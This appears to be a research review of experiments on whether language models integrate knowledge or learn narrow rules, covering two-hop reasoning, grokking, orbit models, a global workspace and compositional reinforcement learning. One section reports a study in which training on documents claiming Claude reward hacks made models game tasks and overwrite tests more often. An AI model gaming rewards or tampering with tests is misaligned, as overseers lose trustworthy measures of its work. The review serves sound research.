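If a method is trained many times, each time on a different random sample, its bias is the gap between the truth and its average answer, and its variance is how much its answers differ from one sample to the next. Noise is error that no method can remove. In one example, the true temperature over a year follows a known cubic formula, and a method has to recover that curve from 30 noisy readings. A quadratic formula is too simple to match the curve, so it has some bias. A formula of degree 10 can match the curve exactly, but it also fits the noise in the readings. The quadratic predicts new temperatures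 better because its lower variance more than makes up for its bias.

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind can do better with a "toolbox" of specialised rules than with one general tool. The same might be true of a model that has data on only a few payment failures. If it uses all its information about cards, clocks and buses, it could rely on an accidental pattern, such as the colour of the buses involved.

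Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can outperform more complex methods, but deny that they do so because they ignore information. They prove that take-the-best and a similar rule that counts the clues on each side give the same answers as a Bayesian learner whose prior assumptions are infinitely strong. A Bayesian learner combines its assumptions with the data, but no amount of data can change infinitely strong assumptions. Regression is close to the opposite extreme, with almost no assumptions. Methods between these extremes use all the data but give it less weight than regression does.

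Parpart and colleagues tested methods across this range on the same 20 datasets. For the rule that counts clues, some method in between did best on every dataset, whatever the number of training examples. They also found that simple rules can lose their advantage as data accumulates. In predicting house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training cases but did worse after 100.

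Good's theorem therefore holds for an agent with suitable assumptions, and the results on simple rules describe learners that have little data and lack such assumptions. A language model's pretraining on an enormous amount of text can provide both data and assumptions for common situations. Even for rare needs, where scarce data should make the argument for specialised rules strongest, a separate rule would have very high variance. The rule for the 8,100th need, for example, would have to be learned from one case in about 16,000 episodes. A habit learned from many kinds of need would have much more data behind it. The trade-off between bias and variance is a reason to expect a successful model to make strong assumptions, and "check whether something outside the code explains this" is as strong an assumption as "check the clocks".

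### How much one score can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to learn from compared with pretraining. Each token of pretraining text can give a model up to about 16 bits, roughly enough to pick one token out of the whole vocabulary. Later in training, the model can predict most of the text, so each token gives it only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a score of success or failure gives at most one bit for a whole episode.

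Ord estimates that an episode takes more than 10,000 tokens for a reasoning task and guesses that it takes about a million for a long agentic task. For each token the model generates, training on tasks that long would provide on the order of a millionth as much information as pretraining provides per token.

A score carries at most one bit, and Ord notes that it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time, because a nearly certain result provides little information. For the agent that finishes 0.7% of its 500-step tasks, the average score carries about 0.06 bits. With 100 rules, the agent's success rate is 9.5% and the average score carries about 0.45 bits. The common rules therefore raise the success rate and make later training more informative.

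Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow ability. He points to the agents that Google DeepMind trained on Atari video games, which became far better than people at individual games. The company had hoped that learning one game would help with others, but it usually made them harder to learn. DeepMind's superhuman Go player couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord expects that as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, models will improve on the tasks developers choose and show fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

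If Ord is right, reinforcement learning may mostly re-weight behaviour that a model already has from pretraining, for example by turning an occasional check into a regular one. Experiments have tested whether it can also add new skills. Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings on the information a model receives, not measures of what it learns, and that scores for partial success could raise those ceilings. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not.

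In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses OpenAI's results for its reasoning models to estimate that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as they would from 100 times as much computation at the time of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on this thin. Neither the estimate nor the objection is evidence about whether the resulting gains are broad or narrow.

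Thousands of narrow rules take a lot of information to learn, which weakens the argument that training with little information favours them. Choosing one response from 10,000 possibilities takes about 13.3 bits, so choosing a separate response for each of 8,100 needs would take about 108,000 bits, or at least 108,000 episodes at one bit each. If pretraining has already given a model some tendency to consider other explanations for a failure, strengthening that tendency could take far less information. The Atari agents learned from scratch, so they had no such tendency to strengthen. However, pretraining may also have supplied many of the narrow rules. Training with little information favours whichever solution needs the smallest change to the model, which could be a general habit or a collection of familiar rules.

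### Habits tied to contexts

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, gives a reason to expect narrow rules. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, describes "shards" as influences on a person's decisions that are activated by particular contexts. If you tell a joke and your friend smiles, the smile is rewarding, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see your friend or to tell the joke. After this happens enough times, you have a friendship shard that affects your decisions in similar situations.

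In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Udell and Noosphere89 describe the same process in artificial networks. When the circuits behind a shard lead to reward, training strengthens them, and the shard becomes more likely to activate on similar inputs. If the payment agent earns a reward after checking the clocks, it should become more likely to check them in similar situations.

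Shard theory's prediction depends on which situations the network represents as similar. If the network represents the situation as "a table of payments", the agent may check the clocks only when it works with payments. If it represents it as "an error that comes back once a year", the same habit could help with a hospital's appointment system. Shard theory can explain why a tendency is tied to a context, but that context may be quite abstract.

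The theory is also mainly about what an agent values. Someone who wants to see a friend may use a train timetable, a weather forecast and what they remember about the friend's allergies, even if the wish arises only in certain contexts. A mind made of shards could therefore have narrow motives and still use a wide range of knowledge to act on them.

### Dividing the work

Businesses might not need any single model to integrate knowledge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers had usually imagined superintelligence as something like the mind of a rational agent. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a comprehensive set of services that perform tasks. On this view, one system could translate contracts, another could check code and a third could forecast demand. Developers could train each system on its own task and would have little reason to reward the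 translation system for knowing about databases.

Such a set of services could still do almost anything, because developers would keep adding to it. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), slides for a workshop talk, Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". The general ability would lie in the process that creates new services, and no individual service would need it.

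However, a narrow task may require broad knowledge. Sotala (2020), also on the Alignment Forum, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The definition includes superhuman translation, which would require a very detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. A translator who doesn't know how a bridge carries its load may choose the wrong word for one of its parts.

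Dividing the work also leaves the problem of deciding which service to use. A company might have excellent database and time-zone services, but the payments will keep failing until something connects the two. If a coordinating model links the database error to the time-zone service, it has integrated knowledge. If it doesn't, the company has to notice the failure and build a service for it, which amounts to adding one more rule by hand. That may work well for a business when the same few failures account for most of the cost, but it works badly when each failure is new.

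### What would settle the dispute

Whether narrow rules are enough depends on how varied the outside knowledge needed is, how often it determines the score, and how much effort a general search takes. All three have large effects in the 500-step example.

The success rate from a fixed number of rules depends on how varied the needs are. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, rules for the 100 most common of the 10,000 kinds of need give a success rate of 9.5%. If all the kinds were equally common, 100 rules would give about 0.7%. If frequencies fell with the square of the rank, so that the second kind was a quarter as common as the first and the third a ninth as common, 100 rules would give 97%.

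The need for outside facts must also affect the score. If an outside fact were decisive at one step in 10,000 instead of one in 100, an agent with no rules would finish the task 95% of the time, and perfect integration could add only 5 percentage points. Graders that miss errors can have the same effect. For example, a repair that ignores the autumn clock change will pass any test that uses only payments from June, so training will reward the agent despite the error.

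Finally, suppose an agent can always find the outside fact it needs but must search its knowledge at every step, and each search has a 0.1% chance of ruining the attempt by leading the agent to act on something irrelevant. It will finish the 500-step task 61% of the time, about as often as an agent with 3,800 rules and no general ability. If that chance rises to 1%, it will finish 0.7% of the time, the same as an agent that never looks for outside facts.

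## Experiments on prediction training: joined facts or separate rules

It is hard to tell whether a language model has joined two facts by itself, because some document in its training data may already have joined them. Researchers often avoid this problem by training a model to predict text about invented people or companies, then asking it questions that no training document answers directly. These experiments show how much integration a model can learn from prediction, without any reward for completing tasks.

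### Facts that work in one direction

Models can fail to generalize even from a single fact. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning a model on invented facts such as "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". When prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called", the model did not predict the name. In general, training on "a is b" did not make a model more likely to produce "b is a", a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

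This may happen because the model is trained to predict text from left to right. When the name comes before the office, being able to predict the office from the name improves the model's score on that sentence, but being able to predict the name from the office does not.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that others have since observed the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text and on large synthetic datasets, so it isn't limited to fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues still found such failures in 2026.

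### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues' main experiment tested out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that doesn't appear in the prompt. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. For example, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and the Aardvark chatbot responds to a country's name with its international calling code. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' answers. Each test prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question, and the model had to answer as that chatbot would, without writing out any reasoning first.

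When the researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, it got at most 6% of its answers right, up from 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots doing other tasks also helped, but only with paraphrases. A plausible reason is that a model can predict identical copies by memorising one string of words, while the easiest way to predict 300 different wordings is to learn what they have in common.

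With enough data, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. Small models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt, so part of the larger models' advantage did not come from recalling training data.

Models did worse still when they had to join two documents. The researchers added text about which company made each chatbot, so one document linked the company Latent to its chatbot Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9% when asked how Latent's assistant and the other companies' assistants would reply.

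The researchers then added reinforcement learning. They prompted a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write a film review as Pangolin. The model earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models that had not been trained on descriptions of Pangolin never found the bonus, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94. Models that had been trained on the descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their reward reached 9.16.

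The descriptions included a fact about Pangolin that led the models to answer in German, which gave reinforcement learning a behavior to strengthen. But after this training, the models also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots, so reinforcement had turned the behavior into a rule that no longer depended on the fact.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could work out a fact that no training document states. They trained models on distance data, and the models inferred geographical locations and used them in other tasks. Suppose, for example, that documents refer to a city only by a code, and put it about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid. No single distance identifies the city, but the three together identify it as Paris. A model that infers this can answer questions about the coded city's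 river or museums.

### The singer's spouse

"Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" is called a two-hop question because a model answering from memory has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge, and his name appears in neither the question nor the answer. Models that know both facts often fail such questions if they have to answer immediately, although Balesni and colleagues note that this gap may be narrowing as models grow. Even a correct answer is weak evidence that a model joined the two facts, because many documents mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together.

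To rule out this shortcut, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3 8B, on 30 paraphrases of every fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

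The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the bridge first. Without written reasoning, all four performed at chance.

One possible explanation was that the models stored the facts in the wrong order. These models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a late one, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. The researchers forced Llama to learn the first fact of each pair in its early layers and the second in later ones, but it still failed. They also trained it to represent the bridge internally whenever it read a two-hop question. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

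Llama did answer some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a shared document lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. If so, the model may not need the bridge when the facts share a document.

The clearest success came from questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for the release year of her favourite language. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time but the real ones only about 65% of the time, so the highest score it could have reached by combining them was about 65%. No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's release year,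 so the model must have combined the two facts.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural, but their experiment supports this only for an invented fact followed by a natural one, the only order they tested. They suspect that models fail with two invented facts because training teaches them to produce "Hay" as the answer to one question and to read "Hay" as the start of another, and the internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this problem because it reads the name back as ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain why a natural second fact makes such a difference.

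### A circuit that forms late

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation. They trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to others, for a total of 40,000 stored facts. The training data also contained some inferred facts, which follow from joining two stored ones. They then tested the models on inferred facts that were not in the training data.

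One model trained on 7.2 inferred facts for every stored fact. After about 14,000 training steps, it had learned its training data almost perfectly but had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. The researchers kept training it on the same data, and after about 50 times as many steps it got nearly all the new combinations right. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. A model trained on 18 inferred facts for every stored fact got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished learning its training data.

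These ratios are high. Each stored fact in this world can be followed by about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 means that training included about 38% of all possible combinations, and a ratio of 18 means it included about 95%. For the office agent with 1,000 facts and 1,000 kinds of situation, 38% would be 380,000 worked examples.

To see what changed during grokking, Wang and colleagues altered the model's internal states at successive checkpoints and measured which changes affected its answers. Early on, the model seemed to go straight from each question to a memorised answer. During the long second phase, it built a circuit in which the lower layers look up the bridge and the upper layers use it to look up the answer.

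Both methods fit the training data, so the score alone doesn't explain why the model switched. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the circuit takes less storage. With N stored facts and φ inferred facts for each of them, the two methods have to hold this many entries:

- memorising: N + φN;
- composing: at most 2N, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and one in the upper layers.

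N was 38,000, excluding the 5% of stored facts that the researchers reserved for another test. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising takes about 312,000 entries and composing takes at most 76,000. Training also included weight decay, which continually shrinks the model's parameters and so favours efficient solutions. When the researchers increased it, grokking happened sooner.

This pressure differs from the one in the selection argument, where training favors integration because integration raises the score on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues' model already fit its training data almost perfectly when the circuit began to form.

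The same count may help explain why Balesni and colleagues' models failed to compose facts. Each of their 450 practice pairs had two stored facts and one inferred fact, so memorising took three entries. Composing would also have taken three, because the second fact needs another copy in the upper layers. Learning to compose would therefore have saved no storage, and Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio of inferred to stored facts may have created too little pressure to learn it.

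The reserved 5% of facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of an inferred fact. The model could not combine them even after 2 million training steps. Its upper layers held copies only of facts it had used as the second step of an inference during training, so the reserved facts were not available there.

That fits the result with Nadia and Scala. Llama's pretraining data probably included many sentences that mention Scala indirectly and then depend on a fact about it, while no training example used the tested birthplaces as a second step. But the order of storage can't be the whole explanation, because forcing Llama to learn such facts in its higher layers did not help.

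The model also slowly learned to combine the reserved facts when Wang and colleagues made its first four layers share their parameters with its last four. Even without this sharing, it had no such trouble with comparisons, such as which of two people is older, because it looks up both ages side by side in the same layers and doesn't need to store anything twice.

In a harder version of the comparison task, the training data left out some people's ages and gave only comparisons between them and others. The trained model worked out most of the missing ages and answered 99.3% of questions correctly, although nobody had trained it to infer ages. Like the models in *Connecting the Dots*, it recovered facts that were not stated in its training data.

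### Data against size

Wang and colleagues also enlarged the invented world while keeping the ratio of inferred to stored facts the same. The extra data did not change how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation, and the models still failed on the reserved facts. Larger models needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same way. In these experiments, then, the mixture of data determined which facts a model could combine.

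That counts against the simplest version of the scale hypothesis. Berglund and colleagues did find that larger models were better at acting on descriptions, but their tasks required skills such as writing German, which a larger model is more likely to have. Wang and colleagues' task required no outside skill. But their models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold in models of commercial size.

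The result also qualifies the selection argument's premise that a general ability works for combinations the model has never seen. The grokked model could combine facts in new ways if it had practised combining them with other facts, but not if it had only memorised them. A payment agent with the same limitation might connect clock changes to the uniqueness rule because it had used both in other problems, yet fail to use what it knows about its own memory.

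Written reasoning could remove this obstacle, as it did for Russ and Hay. But a two-hop question specifies what the model must look up, whereas in the payment repair the agent would have to think of the clocks before it could write about them.

### A model of the planets

Combining facts is one test of integration. Another is whether a model finds the single law behind many observations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems:

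F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its only task was to predict the next positions, which it did almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen.

Accurate predictions don't show how a model makes them, so the researchers tested how it learned something new, using what they call an inductive bias probe. If a model organises its knowledge around masses, velocities and positions, it should be able to learn a new quantity that depends on these from a few examples, then work out its value for other orbits. The researchers made 100 small datasets of such quantities, fine-tuned the model on each, and compared its guesses with those of a learner that was given the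 true masses, velocities and positions. The model often made similar guesses for orbits in very different states, and different guesses for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for the learner that had the true information. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned piecemeal rules rather than a general law.

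Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such rules preserve the set of legal moves but not always the exact board. They trained models to predict moves from game transcripts, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong but still produced one that allowed exactly the right legal moves. If two boards allow the same moves, telling them apart does little to help a model predict legal moves. Nayebi's proof similarly implies that agents can ignore distinctions their goals don't depend on.

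*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The tokens started out unrelated, so the model had to learn which ones stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map, it couldn't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

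They trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, with noise added so the models learned to cope with small errors. They then used probes to measure how well the models' internal activity matched various quantities, on a scale (R²) where 1 is a perfect match.

| Positions the model could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

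A model given many past positions of a planet represented Kepler's ellipses, while a model given only the last two represented Newton's forces. The model given more positions also predicted more accurately, so training on prediction alone favours Kepler's description over Newton's if the model receives enough of the orbit.

This weakens the idea that such a model can learn only a patchwork, since an ellipse is a coherent description of every orbit in the data. But Liu and colleagues didn't show that either model could apply what it represented to a new task, the test Vafa and colleagues used. Probes detect information whether or not the model can use it elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their simulation was also simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

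### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found something closer to integration in a large language model. They report it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarises in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. In any one text, a pattern's effect might reflect only what the model was about to write there, so they averaged over a thousand texts:

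J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ].

Here h is the model's internal state at some layer, and h_final is its state at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. J gives the average effect of a small change in h on h_final. The patterns the researchers found make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and represent at most a few dozen concepts at a time.

In one test, researchers prompted Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's processing, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The edit shows that the model used the intermediate concept, "spider", to answer this two-hop question.

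In another test, researchers asked Claude about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. For each question, they made the same edit inside the model, replacing "France" with "China", and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit could not have changed all four answers. The orbit model, by contrast, seemed to apply a different law to each sample.

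With the active patterns removed altogether, Claude still wrote fluently, classified the mood of a text and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the active pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

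So the same model can use one piece of information flexibly in some tasks and through a separate, practised route in another, which suggests that a model need not rely entirely on either integration or narrow rules. Many processes can read the contents of the workspace, as in the one that Shanahan and Baars proposed as an answer to the frame problem. However, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the separate, competing processors of the original theory.

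The workspace was already present after pretraining, before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. That is evidence against the view that only reinforcement learning can produce mechanisms for integrating knowledge. The orbit model also learned by prediction, but from a single subject. The difference between the two findings is what Cotra would expect, since she argued that varied text pushes a model towards general principles. But the comparison is far from controlled, because Claude is also a much larger model and the tests were different. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model could extend what it knew to a new quantity, while the questions about France required some of the most familiar facts in the training data. Each question about France also specified which fact to supply, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would bring in a relevant fact unasked.

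Gurnee and colleagues also tried changing the workspace through training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns from the workspace.

### Learning to cheat from descriptions of cheating

Training on documents can have a similar effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, such as when a model rewrites the test meant to check its code.

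They used synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers decide what they want a model to believe, have another model write many documents in which that belief is true, and then continue pretraining the first model on them. The model learns by predicting the text, as it would with real web pages, and sees no examples of the behaviour.

Hu and colleagues made two sets of documents, one in which Claude is prone to reward hacking and one in which it never reward hacks. Both sets discuss reinforcement learning and use related keywords about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them is more likely to come from the documents' claims than from their vocabulary.

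They then gave the models tasks that offered some temptation to cheat, such as writing a favourable review of a phone. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after reading that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after reading that it doesn't. For a separate model, Claude Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. More blatant cheating was very rare. After a further round of training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model that had read the set saying that Claude cheats tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set.

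The effect of model size was mixed. The second-largest model did not hack more after reading that Claude cheats, and the researchers don't know why. But the share of responses in which a model reasoned about how to get more reward rose more in larger models, going from 0.5% to 7.3% in the largest. The smallest model sometimes recited facts from the documents instead of using them to think about the request.

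These results show that a description of Claude's behavior can affect what a model does on a task that never mentions the description, but not that the model reasoned from a belief about itself. It may have predicted what Claude would write, given what it had read about Claude. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text than a model would normally read about a single habit (150 million tokens for the first set and 92 million for the second). The models could write down their reasoning in these tests, so the main results don't depend on combining facts silently.

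More realistic later training removed most of the harmful effects. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations weakened them more than reinforcement learning did, probably because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own responses, which the documents had already influenced. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then used supervised fine-tuning, after which reward-seeking almost disappeared. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of the models hacked more, but those trained on documents saying that Claude cheats became substantially more likely to seek reward.

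## Experiments on reinforcement learning: combining skills and carrying them to new domains

Prediction training taught models to combine facts only under fairly narrow conditions. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for getting a whole problem right, which should push a model to combine what it knows if the reward hypothesis is correct. Researchers have mostly tested this on small puzzles, because puzzles let them control which skills a model has learned and which it has practised together. The models could usually write out their reasoning before answering, so they didn't have to combine facts silently, which Balesni and colleagues' models failed to do with two invented facts.

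### Nested functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated learning individual skills from combining them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless labels such as func_16. One function deletes adjacent repeats, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another deletes vowels. Applying the first function to "tihess" and the second to the result gives "ths", but a model can work this out from the labels only if it has learned what each function does.

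In the first stage of training, Llama 3.1 8B solved problems that each used one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on these edited examples, which taught it to apply each function from its label alone. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

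In the second stage, the definitions stayed hidden. Some copies of the model practised single functions and others practised nested pairs, and both were rewarded only for a correct final string. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group, and tested on combinations from the other. To succeed, a model had to nest functions it had only practised one at a time.

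After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model reached about 90% accuracy on single functions but stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three or more. After reinforcement learning on nested pairs, it reached 64% on two functions, 27% on three and about 15% on four, although it had never been trained on more than two. After rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, it reached only 15% on two functions and at most 2.6% on three.

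The types of error also changed. Yuan and colleagues used another model to classify the responses to three-function problems. Without reinforcement learning on pairs, models ignored the nesting in more than half of their responses and misread it in more than a third. With that training, the model never ignored the nesting, and its most common error was to misapply a single function.

This result is better than what Wang and colleagues got from their small transformers, probably largely because Yuan's model could write down "tihes" and read it back before applying the next function.

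The researchers then tested whether the ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. They taught a model the basic skills for both tasks by rejection fine-tuning, then gave it reinforcement learning on strings only. On three-number puzzles, it scored about 17% before the reinforcement learning, 20% after practising single string functions, and 35% after practising both single functions and pairs. Another model that practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

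So practice at combining skills in one task helped with another, provided the model already had the skills the second task needed, as the reward hypothesis predicts. But what carried over may have been modest. Both tasks require a model to use the result of one step in the next, and the main fault that training corrected was stopping after a single function. A habit of checking whether any steps remain would help with both tasks, but it wouldn't lead an agent repairing a payment system to think of the clocks.

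### Practising the parts alone

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, got much weaker results in mathematics. For each pair of skills, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems that each needed one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that needed both. Training improved the separate skills. For example, accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But on problems that combined two skills, most gains were around 6 points or less. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced one or both skills with similar ones.

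Yuan and colleagues think this happened because nothing in the training rewarded combining skills. Their own model failed in the same way when it was trained only on single functions.

The combinations also differ in how much the model has to work out for itself. A nested function shows it exactly what to do and in what order. In one of OMEGA's pairings, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. This factor has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials won't find it. The model has to apply the idea of a common divisor to polynomials, which takes more than doing one practised task after the other. Reinforcement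 learning made no difference on this pairing.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reports much better results for code. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B could write simulations that combined features it had not seen together, such as a moving box and gravity. It fully solved 60–70% of such problems, up from almost none. According to the researchers, the results were better than OMEGA's because a programmer can combine simulations by merging their modules, without inventing a new line of reasoning.

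He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, more directly compared training on single skills with training on combinations of them. Their tasks used data structures, such as lists and trees, in which programs store information. In a single-skill task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it might have to make that same insertion, delete the first item, insert 5 at position 1, and return the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

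Models trained on single operations usually got better at single operations but gained little or nothing on sequences, while models trained on sequences improved on both. The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. On those tasks, every model could do the single operations almost perfectly, but the score of the model trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the composed problems got longer.

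He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model always fails on one unusual kind of input, which makes up 0.5% of its single-skill practice. It will still score 99.5% on single skills. If the unusual input is equally rare in a 20-step task, the model will finish the task about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰). But earlier steps can make the unusual input more common. If it comes up in 10% of steps, the model will finish only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

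Their general result limits the chance of failing a composed task:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single skills. To find C, take each kind of input, divide the number of times it is expected to come up in one composed task by its share of single-skill practice, and use the largest result. C is at least as large as the number of steps. In the example, it is 20 when the unusual input stays rare, which limits the chance of failure to 10%. When the input becomes common, C is 400 and the formula gives a limit of 200%, which guarantees nothing. In tasks with branches, a model may also face several possible next steps at once, which never happens in single-skill practice. Even a perfect score on single skills then guarantees nothing about the whole task.

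Transfer from composed tasks to single skills is easier because the first step of a composed task is itself a single-skill task. If an error on that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model can't get the first step wrong more often than it fails the whole task.

The asymmetry is therefore partly built into the comparison, since only the composed problems give practice both in the single skills and in combining them. He and colleagues also gave both kinds of model the same number of training steps, so the models that practised sequences carried out many more operations. Still, they found, as did Yuan and colleagues and OMEGA, that rewarding a model for separate skills rarely teaches it to combine them. The selection argument relies on tasks that cross domain boundaries, and these experiments suggest that the training itself must include such tasks.

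### Does combination need a seed?

Rewarding combinations may not be enough either. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on arithmetic with 11 numbers. They replaced the numbers with scrambled symbols so that the model couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew. In a composed problem, the answer to each part becomes an input to a later one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to solve single problems. One version also saw worked examples with two parts. Both versions then received reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills and was rewarded for combining them. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the result of Yuan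 and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without any supervised examples of combination.

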